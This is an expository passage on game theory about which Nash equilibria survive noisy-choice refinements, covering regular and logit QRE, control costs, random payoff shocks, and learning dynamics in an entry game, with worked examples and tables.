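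When the same response function has to fit several games, regular QRE imposes restrictions that payoff monotonicity alone does not. If a player chooses the better of two actions 70% of the time when their expected payoffs are 3 and 1, she must do the same in any other game where her two actions have these expected payoffs. She must also choose the better action more than 70% of the time if the expected payoffs are 4 and 1.

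Interior payoff-monotone profiles are enough to define empirical equilibrium, so a Nash equilibrium is empirical if and only if it is a limit of regular QRE. But players need not become more sensitive to payoffs as their behaviour approaches that limit. In matching pennies, one player, Ann, could follow the logit rule with λ going to zero while her opponent's λ goes to infinity. Both choose each side half the time throughout, so the profiles converge to the Nash equilibrium even though Ann becomes less sensitive to payoffs. The equivalence therefore leaves open the possibility that some empirical equilibria are limits only of behaviour like Ann's.

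Velez and Brown prove that the empirical equilibria of a game are exactly the limits of regular QRE whose response functions are utility-maximising in the limit. A sequence of response functions is utility-maximising in the limit if, in every game, QRE based on these functions can converge only to Nash equilibria. Even an empirical equilibrium in which a player uses a weakly dominated action half the time is therefore a limit of play by people who are becoming perfect maximisers. The proof constructs such players using an older model of mistakes.

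### Control costs

Van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, studied players who can make mistakes less likely only by taking more care, which costs them effort. In the version that Velez and Brown use, player i chooses her probabilities to maximise

U_i(σ) − Σ c_i(σ_i(a)),

where the sum runs over all her actions. The cost c_i(x) of giving an action probability x is infinite at x = 0 and falls to zero at x = 1. It is strictly convex, so its slope c_i′(x) is steeply negative for small x and rises towards zero as x grows.

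To find the best probabilities, consider moving a little probability from action b to action a. For each unit moved, the player gains U_i(a, σ) − U_i(b, σ) and her costs change by c_i′(σ_i(a)) − c_i′(σ_i(b)). At the optimum the two must be equal:

U_i(a, σ) − U_i(b, σ) = c_i′(σ_i(a)) − c_i′(σ_i(b)).

The slope rises with probability, so the right-hand side is positive exactly when a is more likely than b. The left-hand side is positive exactly when a has the higher payoff. The player's choices are therefore payoff-monotone, and her responses satisfy all four conditions for regularity.

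We can also use the equation in reverse, to find costs that explain observed behaviour. In the earlier example from the entry game with g = 1 and l = 3, entrants come in 1% of the time and incumbents plan to fight 40% of the time. Planning to fight lowers the incumbent's payoff by 0.01 on average, so the slope of her cost function must be 0.01 higher at probability 0.6 than at 0.4. We can set the slope to −0.001 at 0.6, −0.011 at 0.4 and zero at 1, and join these points with straight lines. Below 0.4 we let the slope at probability x be −0.0044/x, which meets the line at 0.4 and makes the cost infinite at zero. With these costs, fighting 40% of the time is the incumbent's best choice. Her total cost is only 0.0016, but fighting less often would raise it by more than it would raise her payoff from the game.

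The same construction works for any interior payoff-monotone strategy. The slope starts near zero at the player's most likely action and falls by the payoff difference at each step to the next most likely action. Payoff monotonicity makes this possible. A less likely action always has a lower payoff, so the slope falls as probability falls, as required. Equally likely actions have equal payoffs, so they never require two slopes at one point.

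The theorem about limits also requires the costs to vanish as play approaches the equilibrium. The entrant loses 0.6 by entering, so the slope of her cost function has to be 0.6 higher at 0.99 than at 0.01. If the slope rose in a straight line between these two probabilities, the cost of a probability of one half would be about 0.07, and it would not shrink as entry became rarer. Velez and Brown therefore put almost the whole change in slope just above the smallest probability, for example between 0.01 and 0.02. As entry becomes rarer, this interval moves towards zero, and the cost of any fixed positive probability vanishes. The incumbent's costs vanish too, since the payoff difference they must account for is no larger than the rate of entry.

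Every empirical equilibrium is therefore a limit of play by people whose control costs vanish. This is only a limited defence of the dominated equilibria, because the theorem shows only that suitable costs exist. The proof constructs a separate cost function for each player and each step of the sequence to fit the behaviour that the costs are meant to explain. Shrinking a given set of cost functions proportionally usually yields only a few of these equilibria.

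### How steep costs must be to remove dominated actions

Van Damme asked which equilibria remain viable when infinitesimal control costs are added to a game. The answer depends on how fast the cost rises near probability zero. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 3, player 1 gains 2ε from choosing a1 instead of a2 if player 2 slips to b2 with probability ε. Player 1's control costs are proportional to δ, which also goes to zero, so the result depends on whether ε or δ shrinks faster.

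The table shows the result for three cost functions when both players have the same cost function. The last column compares two mistakes by the same player, one that loses 2 and one that loses 1.

| Cost of probability x | Limiting probability of a1 | Frequency of the worse mistake relative to the milder one |
|---|---|---|
| δ(x ln x − x + 1) | 0.50 | goes to 0 |
| −δ ln x | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| δ(1/x − 1) | 1 | 0.71 |

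The costs in the top row give the logit rule with λ = 1/δ. They are finite at zero probability, but their slope there is infinite, so players use every action. *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) describes an equivalent derivation in which players enjoy randomising, in proportion to the entropy of their strategy. Under logit, player 2's mistakes become rare so quickly as δ falls that player 1 has almost nothing to gain from avoiding a2, and in the limit chooses a1 and a2 equally often. With the costs in the bottom row, ε shrinks only like the square root of δ. The gain from avoiding a2 then far exceeds the control cost, and only the perfect equilibrium survives.

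The pattern extends to all two-player games. Let the costs be δf(x), where f may differ between players. If x f′(x) goes to minus infinity as x goes to zero, every limit is trembling-hand perfect. Suppose that some strategy m weakly dominated player 1's limiting strategy. Near the limit, the payoff from m would be higher by at least a fixed multiple of the probability ε of some action of player 2. Player 2's first-order condition keeps −δf′(ε) bounded, so ε/δ grows without limit. But the extra control cost of moving towards m is at most a fixed multiple of δ, so player 1 would gain by moving, which contradicts the optimality of her choices. Her limiting strategy is therefore undominated, which is enough for perfection with two players. With three players, a dominated action may do worse only when two opponents slip at once, which is so rare that the costs in the bottom row no longer suffice.

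Control costs do not justify proper equilibrium, though. Properness requires the worse of two mistakes to become infinitely rarer than the milder one. Of the costs in the table, only those behind logit have this effect, and they are too flat near zero to remove dominated actions. With logarithmic costs, for example, a mistake that loses twice as much stays half as frequent however small the costs become.

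Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, reach similar conclusions with a related model. Their players choose an intended strategy and the probability of carrying it out correctly, while the analyst fixes what happens after a slip. They apply the model to a close relative of the game with payoffs of 2 and 3, and assume that a player who slips picks either action with equal probability. They calculate a limiting probability of 3/4 for player 1's undominated action. The correct figure is 2/3, because their equation doubles the loss from player 1's slips, but the dominated action survives either way. They write that, close to the limit, the cost of full control "exceeds the benefit that it brings".

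### Limits of logit QRE

Most experimental work with QRE uses the logit rule with the same λ for every player. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the limits of logit QRE as λ goes to infinity include only some of a game's Nash equilibria. The game with payoffs of 2 and 3 has just one logit limit, in which player 1 chooses a1 half the time. This mixture has the most dominated play of any that Velez and Brown's test allows.

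In the entry game with g = 1 and l = 3, let e be the probability of entry and q the probability that the incumbent fights. A logit QRE satisfies

e / (1 − e) = exp(λ(1 − 4q)) and q / (1 − q) = exp(−λe).

If q stays above 1/4 by a fixed amount as e goes to zero, e shrinks exponentially in λ. The product λe then also goes to zero, so q must go to 1/2. The only other possibility is that q goes to 1/4. Entry can then decline slowly enough for λe to approach ln 3, the value at which the incumbent fights a quarter of the time. With a common λ, logit QRE therefore approach only two deterrence equilibria, those at the ends of the range from 1/4 to 1/2.

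Every value in between becomes reachable if each player has her own λ. For q = 0.4, an entrant with λ = 10 enters about 0.25% of the time, and the incumbent needs a λ of about 164 to respond to so small a chance of entry and fight 40% of the time. If the entrant's λ rises to 20, the incumbent's must rise to about 66,000. If the ratio between the two is fixed, however large it is, only the ends of the range are reachable.

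Both players could use the same regular response function, as long as it is not logit, so the intermediate equilibria do not require one player to be vastly more precise than the other. The function would have to turn a payoff advantage of e into a probability of 0.6 and an advantage of 0.6 into a probability of 1 − e. A player with this function reacts sharply to tiny differences but still errs occasionally when differences are large. Logit excludes this combination because its response to small differences determines its response to large ones.

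McKelvey and Palfrey also proposed a way to select a single equilibrium. At λ = 0, uniform play is the only logit QRE. As λ changes, the logit QRE form smooth curves, and the curve that begins at uniform play, the principal branch, leads to one Nash equilibrium in almost all games. In the entry game it runs as follows:

| λ | Probability of entry | Probability of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
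| 1 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Entry falls at first because it is unprofitable when the incumbent fights half the time. But about three in ten potential entrants still enter, often enough that the incumbent fights less. Once the probability of fighting, q, drops below 1/4, entry becomes profitable, and the branch ends at (In, Acquiesce).

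The deterrence limits lie on a separate curve that appears only when λ reaches about 3.2. At λ = 5, this curve contains one QRE with an entry probability of 0.008 and a fighting probability of 0.49, and another with probabilities of 0.13 and 0.35. As λ grows, the two QRE approach the equilibria with q = 1/2 and q = 1/4 respectively. Bland and Turocy explain that curves other than the principal branch typically connect two Nash equilibria in this way and turn back at some finite λ. A program that only raised λ step by step from zero would never find these curves. Even the principal branch can turn back, so they recommend following a curve along its length rather than raising λ at every step.

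Logit QRE and closely related concepts therefore give three different predictions. The principal branch selects only entry. The set of all logit limits also includes deterrence with q = 1/2 and q = 1/4, and regular QRE adds deterrence with every q in between. Citing McKelvey and Palfrey's selection as evidence against deterrence relies on the starting point at λ = 0. That starting point describes how a population might gain experience, but it has no bearing on whether deterrence would be stable once people expected it.

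The selection also depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying the entrant's payoffs by five, so that g = 5 and l = 15, changes neither the Nash equilibria nor the survivors of Velez and Brown's test. But the entrant now learns to stay out before the incumbent learns to acquiesce. At λ = 1 entry has fallen below 1%, and the principal branch ends at deterrence with q = 1/2. If the payoffs are dollars, this may be a sensible prediction, since people with more at stake may well take more care. If they are utilities, which have no common unit across people, the selection depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

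*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* defines a model between logit and regular QRE by requiring symmetry across players and actions in addition to the regularity conditions. It also determines which equilibrium the principal branch selects in two-by-two coordination games.

### Treating separate games separately

The logit rule became standard largely because it is convenient. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, offer a better reason, based on how people play two unrelated games at once. In the composite game, each player chooses an action in game G and an action in game H, and her payoff is the sum of her payoffs in the two. A theory permits bracketing if, whenever it allows a profile p in G and a profile q in H, it also allows players to follow p and q independently in the composite game. It may allow other behaviour there too. Without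 this property, an analyst would have to ask what else the players were doing before studying any one game.

Suppose that a theory assigns at least one profile to every game, permits bracketing, treats all players alike and satisfies expectation-monotonicity, meaning that no action is more likely than one with a higher expected payoff. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that its predictions must then be either all Nash equilibria or all logit QRE with a single λ across all games.

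The proof starts from a test game in which only player 1 has a choice. She gets x from h and nothing from ℓ. If the theory allows her never to choose ℓ when x is 1, it must be a refinement of Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, she might sometimes choose a in another game although b gave her, say, 0.01 more. We could then combine 101 copies of that game with the test game. Choosing b in every copy together with ℓ would give her 1.01 − 1 = 0.01 more than choosing a in every copy together with h. But under independent play she would never choose the better combination, because it contains ℓ, and would sometimes choose the worse one. This would violate the rule that better actions are at least as likely.

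If the theory always gives ℓ some probability, Sandomirskiy and colleagues first show that every action in every game must have positive probability and that actions with equal payoffs must be equally likely. Let o(x) be the odds of h in the test game with payoff x, meaning h's probability divided by ℓ's, and combine the games with payoffs x, y and x + y. Choosing h in the first two games and ℓ in the last pays x + y. So does choosing ℓ in the first two and h in the last. Under independent play, the first combination is o(x) × o(y) / o(x + y) times as likely as the second, so the two are equally likely only if

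o(x + y) = o(x) × o(y).

The only monotone solution is o(x) = exp(λx), which is the logit rule.

Logit is the only regular QRE that permits bracketing, meaning that a player can treat games separately and still be payoff-monotone in the combined game. Under another regular response function, a player could choose h over ℓ 75% of the time when it pays 1 more and 80% of the time when it pays 2 more. Suppose she plays two games of the first kind and one of the second, and treats them separately. She then chooses h, h and ℓ with probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.2, or about 11%, and ℓ, ℓ and h with probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Both combinations pay 2 more than choosing ℓ every time, so her behaviour is payoff-monotone in each game but not in the combined game. Under logit, a player who chose h 75% of the time in the first kind of game would choose it 90% of the time in the second, and the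 two combinations would be equally likely.

The theorem is a good argument for using logit as a modelling convention, but a poor argument that logit describes how people behave. It implies that λ is the same in every game, which McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected experimentally in 2000, as Sandomirskiy and colleagues acknowledge. If the theory need not treat players alike, each player can have her own λ, but it must still be constant across games. The result also depends on players caring only about expected payoffs. If the theory need only respect first-order dominance, in which one action is at least as likely as another to pay more than any given amount, a larger family of models is allowed. Players in these models may respond to other summaries of an action's possible payoffs, such as a weighted average of the lowest, the highest and the mean.

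Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium permits bracketing. Empirical equilibrium does not, as this game shows:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **b** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **c** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 chooses L in every Nash equilibrium, so player 1 may mix a, b and c in any way. If player 2 deviates from L by mistake with probability ε, b yields ε less than a, and c yields 2ε less than a. Therefore, every mixture in which a is at least as likely as b, and b at least as likely as c, is part of an empirical equilibrium. For example, player 1 could choose a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

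Suppose the two players play two copies of this game at once, and player 1 uses that mixture independently in each. She chooses (b, b) with probability 0.16, and (a, c) and (c, a) with probability 0.05 each. In any weakly payoff-monotone profile close to this one, (b, b) must have a strictly higher expected payoff than both (a, c) and (c, a). If player 2 slips with probability ε1 in the first copy and ε2 in the second, (b, b) loses ε1 + ε2, (a, c) loses 2ε2 and (c, a) loses 2ε1. But ε1 + ε2 is the average of 2ε1 and 2ε2, so it cannot be smaller than both. The independent profile is therefore not an empirical equilibrium of the combined game. A mixture used independently in both copies survives only if the square of b's probability equals the product of a's and c's, so that each further loss of ε divides the probability by the same factor, as under logit.

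Whether a dominated equilibrium survives can therefore depend on what the analyst counts as a single game. The natural choice is whatever the players themselves treat as a single game. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite an experiment by James Bland (2019) in which most subjects treated the parts of a composite game separately even when this lowered their payoffs. For such people, payoff monotonicity is a more credible assumption about each game on its own than about all combinations of their choices. An analyst can defend applying the test to each game separately on these grounds, but then has to give up the idea that the test needs no assumptions about how people see the situation.

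## Random payoff shocks and why they select fewer equilibria

Random payoff shocks are an older explanation of noisy choice than control costs. Each player always chooses her best action, but a small private component of her payoffs varies from one occasion to the next, so her choices look random to everybody else. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, used this idea to explain mixed strategies. Van Damme (1987), in *Incomplete Information*, calls games with such payoffs disturbed games and thinks it realistic that players are always slightly unsure of one another's payoffs.

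### Exact maximisation of disturbed payoffs

In the earlier game of chicken, if player 2 chooses A with probability y, player 1's payoff from A exceeds the payoff from B by 4 − 5y. If player 1 chooses A with probability x, the difference for player 2 is 8 − 9x. In the mixed equilibrium, x is 8/9 and y is 4/5, so both players are indifferent between A and B and have no reason to mix in exactly these proportions.

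Suppose that each player privately receives a bonus for choosing A, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Player 1 chooses A whenever her bonus exceeds 5y − 4, and player 2 does so whenever hers exceeds 9x − 8. Solving the two conditions together gives cut-offs of about −0.077 and −0.057, so player 1 chooses A 88.3% of the time and player 2 78.5%, although neither ever randomises. As the bonuses shrink, these frequencies approach 8/9 for player 1 and 4/5 for player 2.

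Harsanyi proved that small private shocks can explain mixed equilibria in this way for almost all payoff tables. The exceptions include games with the exact ties that let players use weakly dominated actions in equilibrium. In those games, the form of the shocks can determine which equilibria are limits as the shocks shrink to zero.

Harsanyi attached a shock to every combination of actions. In the original, "structural" version of QRE, McKelvey and Palfrey attached one to each of the player's own actions instead. Player i then chooses the action a with the highest value of

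U_i(a, σ) + x_i(a),

where x_i(a) is her shock for a. Her probability of choosing an action is the probability that it has the highest total. A structural QRE is a QRE whose response functions arise in this way. The shocks may represent errors in judging payoffs or tastes that the researcher has left out. If they are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, the result is the logit rule.

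### Unrestricted shocks exclude nothing

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how easily one can choose shocks that produce a desired pattern of choices. Suppose option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2, and we want a player to choose option 1 with probability 0.9. We give option 2 no shock, and option 1 a shock of 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. This shock is zero on average, but it makes option 1 look better with probability 0.9.

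Requiring both shocks to have the same distribution does not help. Suppose option 2's shock is uniform between −10 and 10, and option 1's shock is 2 higher, except that we subtract 20 if the result exceeds 10. Both shocks are then uniform between −10 and 10, but option 1's is still higher by 2 nine times out of ten.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that such constructions can reproduce any interior profile of any finite game, even if each player's shocks must be independent across actions, or must all have the same distribution. The observed frequencies fix every player's expected payoffs, so we can construct each player's shocks separately. Haile and colleagues do not regard this as a criticism of QRE itself, but it means a good fit in a single game, however often people play it, is uninformative unless the researcher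 has restricted the shocks in advance.

As the shocks vanish, the limits must be Nash equilibria, but Velez and Brown show that every Nash equilibrium is such a limit, so vanishing shocks rule none of them out. For any Nash equilibrium σ*, we can give each player i a shock that slightly favours action a with probability σ*_i(a). Every action she uses in σ* is a best response, so the shock makes the favoured action her only best response. She therefore plays exactly σ*_i, however small the shocks are. In Myerson's two-by-two game, always adding a tiny bonus to a2 and b2 sustains (a2, b2).

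### The middle one of three actions

One remedy is to allow only shocks that make choices payoff-monotone. Goeree and colleagues prove that interchangeable shocks do this. A player's shocks are interchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when we swap the labels of her actions, as it does when the shocks are independent draws from one distribution.

If the shocks are not interchangeable, even ordinary-looking ones can violate monotonicity. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3 and have independent, normally distributed shocks, with a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. The player then chooses the worst option about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues put the worst option's probability at about one half, which is too high for these variances, but the example still violates monotonicity.

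Interchangeable shocks, however, exclude some payoff-monotone behaviour too. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, demonstrate this with the following game:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 100, 100 | 101, 0 |
| **a2** | 100, 100 | 102, 0 |
| **a3** | 100, 100 | 104, 0 |

Player 2 chooses b1 in every Nash equilibrium, so player 1 may mix her actions in any way. But a3 weakly dominates a2, and a2 weakly dominates a1. If player 2 chooses b2 with probability 0.01, player 1's expected payoffs from a1, a2 and a3 are 100.01, 100.02 and 100.04. The gap between a2 and a3 is twice the gap between a1 and a2, and this ratio stays the same as b2 becomes rarer.

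Suppose player 1 chooses a1, a2 and a3 with probabilities 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62. These probabilities have the same order as the payoffs whenever b2 has positive probability, so letting the probability of b2 go to zero gives an empirical equilibrium. Interchangeable shocks cannot produce this behaviour, because they never give a2 a probability above 1/3.

To see why, let d be the payoff gap between a1 and a2, so that the gap between a2 and a3 is 2d. Suppose the three shocks are 0, x and y in some order, with 0 < x < y. Setting the lowest to zero loses nothing, because adding the same amount to all three shocks does not affect the choice. Interchangeability makes the six possible orders equally likely:

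| Shock to a1 | Shock to a2 | Shock to a3 | When a2 is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | y | never |
| x | 0 | y | never |
| y | 0 | x | never |
| x | y | 0 | y > 2d |
| 0 | y | x | y − x > 2d |
| y | x | 0 | y − x < d and x > 2d |

The conditions in the last two rows contradict each other, so a2 is best in at most two of the six orders. This holds for any x and y, so the overall probability of a2 is at most 1/3. Shocks of 0, 10 and 12.5 with d = 1 reach this bound, giving the three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

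The logit rule shows how severe the restriction can be. Let r = exp(λd). Then a2 is r times as likely as a1, and a3 is r² times as likely as a2, so the probability of a2 is

r / (1 + r + r³).

This equals 1/3 when r is 1 and falls as r rises. For a1 to have a probability of 3%, r must be about 3.08, but then a2 has a probability of only 9% and a3 has 88%. Giving each player her own λ does not help, since the formula involves only player 1's. Control costs can give a1, a2 and a3 probabilities of exactly 3%, 35% and 62%.

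In the empirical equilibria of this game, a1 is no more likely than a2, and a2 is no more likely than a3. These mixtures form a triangle, and a2 has a probability above 1/3 in a third of its area. The mixtures in that part cannot arise from interchangeable shocks, which therefore exclude at least a third of the empirical equilibria by area.

### Why no other monotone shocks do better

Shocks can produce payoff-monotone choice without being interchangeable. With two actions, for example, independent normal shocks with different variances do so. This leaves open whether some less symmetric distribution could give a2 a probability of 35%.

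Velez and Brown prove that none can, provided that the same distribution yields payoff-monotone responses whatever the expected payoffs are. Suppose first that a1, a2 and a3 all have the same payoff. Each must then have probability 1/3, so each has the largest shock a third of the time. Now lower a1's payoff by D and raise a3's by E, where E is at least D. This changes the probability of a2 in two ways:

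- It loses the cases in which its own shock is the largest but a3's is less than E behind.
- It gains some of the cases in which a1's shock is the largest but a2's is second and less than D behind.

We can compare a2's loss with its gain by taking each payoff change separately. If we only raise a3's payoff by E, a1 and a2 still tie, so they lose equal amounts. a2's loss therefore equals the probability that a1's shock is the largest and a3's is less than E behind. If we only lower a1's payoff by D, a2 and a3 still tie, so they gain equal amounts. a2's gain is therefore at most the probability that a1's shock is the largest and a3's is second and less than D behind. Since D is no greater than E, the gain is no greater than the loss, and a2 ends with at most 1/3.

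The argument requires tied actions to be equally likely, even at payoffs that need not occur in the game under study. It also works for Harsanyi's more general shocks, once we average them over the other players' actions.

The general theorem applies whenever at least one player has three or more actions. We can then choose payoffs so that no such shock model reaches any point in some neighbourhood of an empirical equilibrium, even if the shocks are large. In the game used to prove this, every player except player 1 has a strictly dominant action. If they all play their dominant actions, player 1 gets 5 whatever she does. Otherwise, she gets 1 from her worst action, 4 from her best and 2 from each of the rest.

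With three actions, one empirical equilibrium gives the actions probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. In any payoff-monotone profile close to it, a1 and a2 have different probabilities and so must have different payoffs. Some player must therefore occasionally deviate from a dominant action. The payoff gaps then have a ratio of 1 to 2, as before, and no monotone shocks can give a2 a probability near 0.4. With K actions, each of the middle actions can have a probability above 1/K in an empirical equilibrium, but not under monotone shocks.

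For structural QRE, the theorem only needs to assume that the equilibria are payoff-monotone in every game. This implies monotone responses, because we can give a player any expected payoffs by choosing a game in which those payoffs don't depend on the others' actions. Velez and Brown left open whether this step is valid for Harsanyi's shocks, so the theorem assumes monotone responses directly for those.

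### Firm equilibria and logit limits

Van Damme used disturbed games to refine Nash equilibrium. He called a Nash equilibrium firm if it is the limit of equilibria of disturbed games with interchangeable shocks that shrink uniformly to zero. Firm equilibria and the limits of logit QRE are empirical because they are limits of payoff-monotone behaviour. The theorem shows that in some games both sets omit empirical equilibria.

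Neither set satisfies admissibility. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 3, suppose we draw both players' shocks from a fixed, continuous, interchangeable distribution with a finite mean and multiply them by a factor δ that shrinks to zero. Choosing b2 lowers player 2's payoff by at least 1, so she does it only when her unscaled shocks differ by at least 1/δ. Because the shocks have a finite mean, the probability of such a difference shrinks faster than δ. Player 1's gain from avoiding a2 therefore becomes negligible compared with her own shocks, and in the limit she chooses this dominated action half the time. No shocks of this kind can remove a2, although sufficiently steep control costs could.

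By the same reasoning, scaling both players' shocks by a common factor δ leads to probabilities of 1/3 each in the three-action game. More equilibria can be reached if player 1's shocks can shrink faster than player 2's. The logit limits then form a curve from equal probabilities to a3 played with probability 1. Other interchangeable shocks reach points off that curve, such as probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for a1, a2 and a3. None of these shocks leads to a probability above 1/3 for a2.

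### Two actions and an open question

The theorem settles whether shocks added to payoffs can produce every regular QRE in a single game, a question that Goeree and colleagues left open in 2005. They had shown that some regular response functions cannot come from such shocks, but this difference might appear only when one compares behaviour across games.

In their own example, a version of matching pennies with one payoff raised to 9, the regular QRE make up a sixth of all profiles, and independent, identically distributed shocks can reach all of them if we adjust the size of each player's shocks. This works because a player with two actions has only one payoff difference and one probability to match. Larger shocks bring the probability of the better action closer to 1/2, and smaller shocks bring it closer to 1. This is also why logit with separate values of λ could reach every surviving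 deterrence equilibrium in the entry game. With three actions, there are two payoff differences and two probabilities to match, and Velez and Brown's theorem shows that even complete freedom to choose among monotone shock distributions is sometimes not enough.

However, a third action does not always create a gap. In the earlier game between Underdog and Top Dog, Underdog has three possible bids and bids 15 with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2 in the surviving mixed equilibria. Near these equilibria, bidding 20 lowers Underdog's payoff by about 15, while bidding 15 gives only slightly less than bidding 10. The large payoff difference is between the worst bid and the middle one, the reverse of the pattern that the bound requires. As the shocks vanish, Underdog stops bidding 20 and in effect chooses between 10 and 15. Logit with separate values of λ can then reach all these equilibria.

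### Defect or useful content?

Goeree and colleagues regard the additional restrictions of shock models as a defect, because the restrictions follow from the assumption that shocks add to payoffs and not from any economic principle. One restriction is that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves choices unchanged. But people make 25-cent errors much more often when a decision involves hundreds of dollars than when it involves pennies. Another restriction is that raising a3's payoff must affect the probability of a1 exactly as much as raising a1's payoff affects the probability of a3.

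Velez and Brown add that people may find two actions similar for reasons unrelated to the difference in their payoffs. Someone might see at once that a1 is a poor choice but find a2 and a3 hard to compare, even though the payoffs of a2 and a3 differ by more than those of a1 and a2. Probabilities of 0.03, 0.35 and 0.62 would then be unsurprising.

The distribution of the shocks can also depend on payoffs. In *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025), each player has a set of possible joint distributions of the shocks and uses the one that maximizes the expected value of her best disturbed payoff. The proof of the one-third bound uses a fixed distribution, so it does not cover this model.

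Haile and colleagues point out that a theory's fit to data is informative only to the extent that the theory could have failed to fit. Shock models would fail if choices violated the one-third bound. An experimenter can test this by offering three actions with suitable payoff gaps and counting how often people choose the middle one.

Such an experiment would test three assumptions at once: that shocks add to payoffs, that responses are payoff-monotone, and that the shocks have the same distribution in every game. Haile and colleagues call the last assumption invariance. They consider it strong, since higher stakes may change the shocks, but they derive other tests from it. For example, suppose an experimenter changes the payoffs and ranks a player's actions by how much their expected payoffs have risen. Under invariance, the total probability of the top k actions cannot fall, for any k.

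A frequency of 35% would be poor evidence against shock models. Its difference from one third would reach two standard errors only with about 3,200 choices. The bound is also sensitive to the rule for ties: if the probabilities of tied actions could differ by one percentage point, the same proof would give a bound of almost 37%. But payoff monotonicity allows the middle action a probability of nearly 50%, and a frequency of 45% would be much stronger evidence against shock models.

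The restriction is therefore useful for testing shock models, but it is a weak reason to call an equilibrium implausible. An analyst who rejects an equilibrium because monotone shocks cannot reach it needs evidence that noise takes the form of additive shocks with a fixed distribution. Evidence that people choose better actions more often is not enough. Velez and Brown's test does not require this assumption about noise, but it keeps more equilibria.

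## Learning and evolution as a reason dominated actions persist

Models of noisy choice describe how players respond to payoffs at a given moment. Dominated actions may also persist because players stop getting the relevant experience before they learn to avoid them. Learning also matters for the dynamic reading of Velez and Brown's test, in which play approaches an equilibrium while choice frequencies remain payoff-monotone. Standard models of learning do not always produce this pattern.

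### Growth rates and frequencies

Evolutionary game theory replaces each player with a large population whose members meet members of the other populations at random. Each member uses one action at a time, so an action's probability becomes the share of the population that uses it. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, calls a rule for how these shares change "monotonic" if an action with a higher payoff than another always has a higher growth rate. These rules are also called payoff-monotone dynamics.

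The best-known example is the replicator dynamic, in which the growth rate of an action's share of the population equals the action's payoff minus the population's average payoff. It began as a model of reproduction, with payoffs as numbers of offspring, but imitation can produce similar dynamics. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) models a person who reconsiders her action by meeting a "mentor", whom she is more likely to copy if her own payoff is low or the mentor's is high. If mentors are a random sample of the population, people copy common actions more often than rare ones because they meet more people who use them.

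In a payoff-monotone dynamic, strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates, whereas in a payoff-monotone profile they have larger shares. Suppose that 80% of incumbents plan to fight and that fighting yields a slightly lower payoff than acquiescing. This profile is not payoff-monotone, because the action with the lower payoff has the larger share. A payoff-monotone dynamic requires only that the share planning to fight fall, and the fall may be very small.

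### The entry game under the replicator dynamic

In the entry game with g = 1 and l = 3, let e be the share of entrants who come in and q the share of incumbents who plan to fight. Entering pays 1 − 4q more than staying out, and fighting pays e less than acquiescing. The replicator dynamic is therefore

de/dt = e(1 − e)(1 − 4q) and dq/dt = −q(1 − q)e.

Fighting always declines, and the second equation implies that the logarithm of its odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), falls at rate e. The total fall depends on how much entry occurs before entry dies out.

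Suppose that 80% of incumbents plan to fight and 10% of entrants come in. Entering then has a payoff 2.2 lower than staying out, so the share of entrants who come in shrinks roughly like exp(−2.2t). Integrated over all future time, that share totals only about 0.048. The log odds of planning to fight fall by the same amount, from 1.386 to 1.338, and the share of incumbents who plan to fight settles at 79%.

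We can find the exact end point without solving for time, because the quantity

q(1 − q)³ / (1 − e)

remains constant along every path. The table gives the results for several starting points.

| Entry at the start | Fighting at the start | Where play ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | no entry, 79% plan to fight |
| 90% | 80% | no entry, 49% plan to fight |
| 10% | 50% | no entry, 47% plan to fight |
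| 50% | 50% | everyone enters, nobody fights |

Deterrence passes Velez and Brown's test only if q is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the end point in the first row fails and the others pass. In the second row, heavy entry at the start gives incumbents more experience of how much fighting lowers their payoffs, and more of them stop fighting before entry stops.

If every combination of starting shares is equally likely, 55% of paths end with entry, 10% at a deterrence equilibrium that the test keeps, and 35% at one it rejects. The disagreement is therefore not confined to a few unusual paths, although these percentages are not a forecast, since real populations do not start at random.

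### Which dominated actions learning removes

Strictly dominated actions do not survive in this way. If b always has a higher payoff than a, the payoff difference has a positive minimum, because a finite game has finitely many combinations of actions. The growth rate of b's share then exceeds that of a's by at least some fixed amount, so the ratio of a's share to b's falls to zero. Viossat credits the result for monotonic dynamics to Nachbar's *"Evolutionary" selection dynamics in games* (1990). The result requires every action to be in use at the start, since players cannot imitate an action that nobody uses.

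Nachbar also studied games in which repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves a single profile. Under the dynamics he considered, play converges in these games if the deletions use strict dominance, or if they use weak dominance and the game is "small" in a sense he defines. But convergence does not guarantee that play reaches the remaining profile. In the entry game, deleting Fight and then Out leaves only (In, Acquiesce), yet many paths converge to deterrence.

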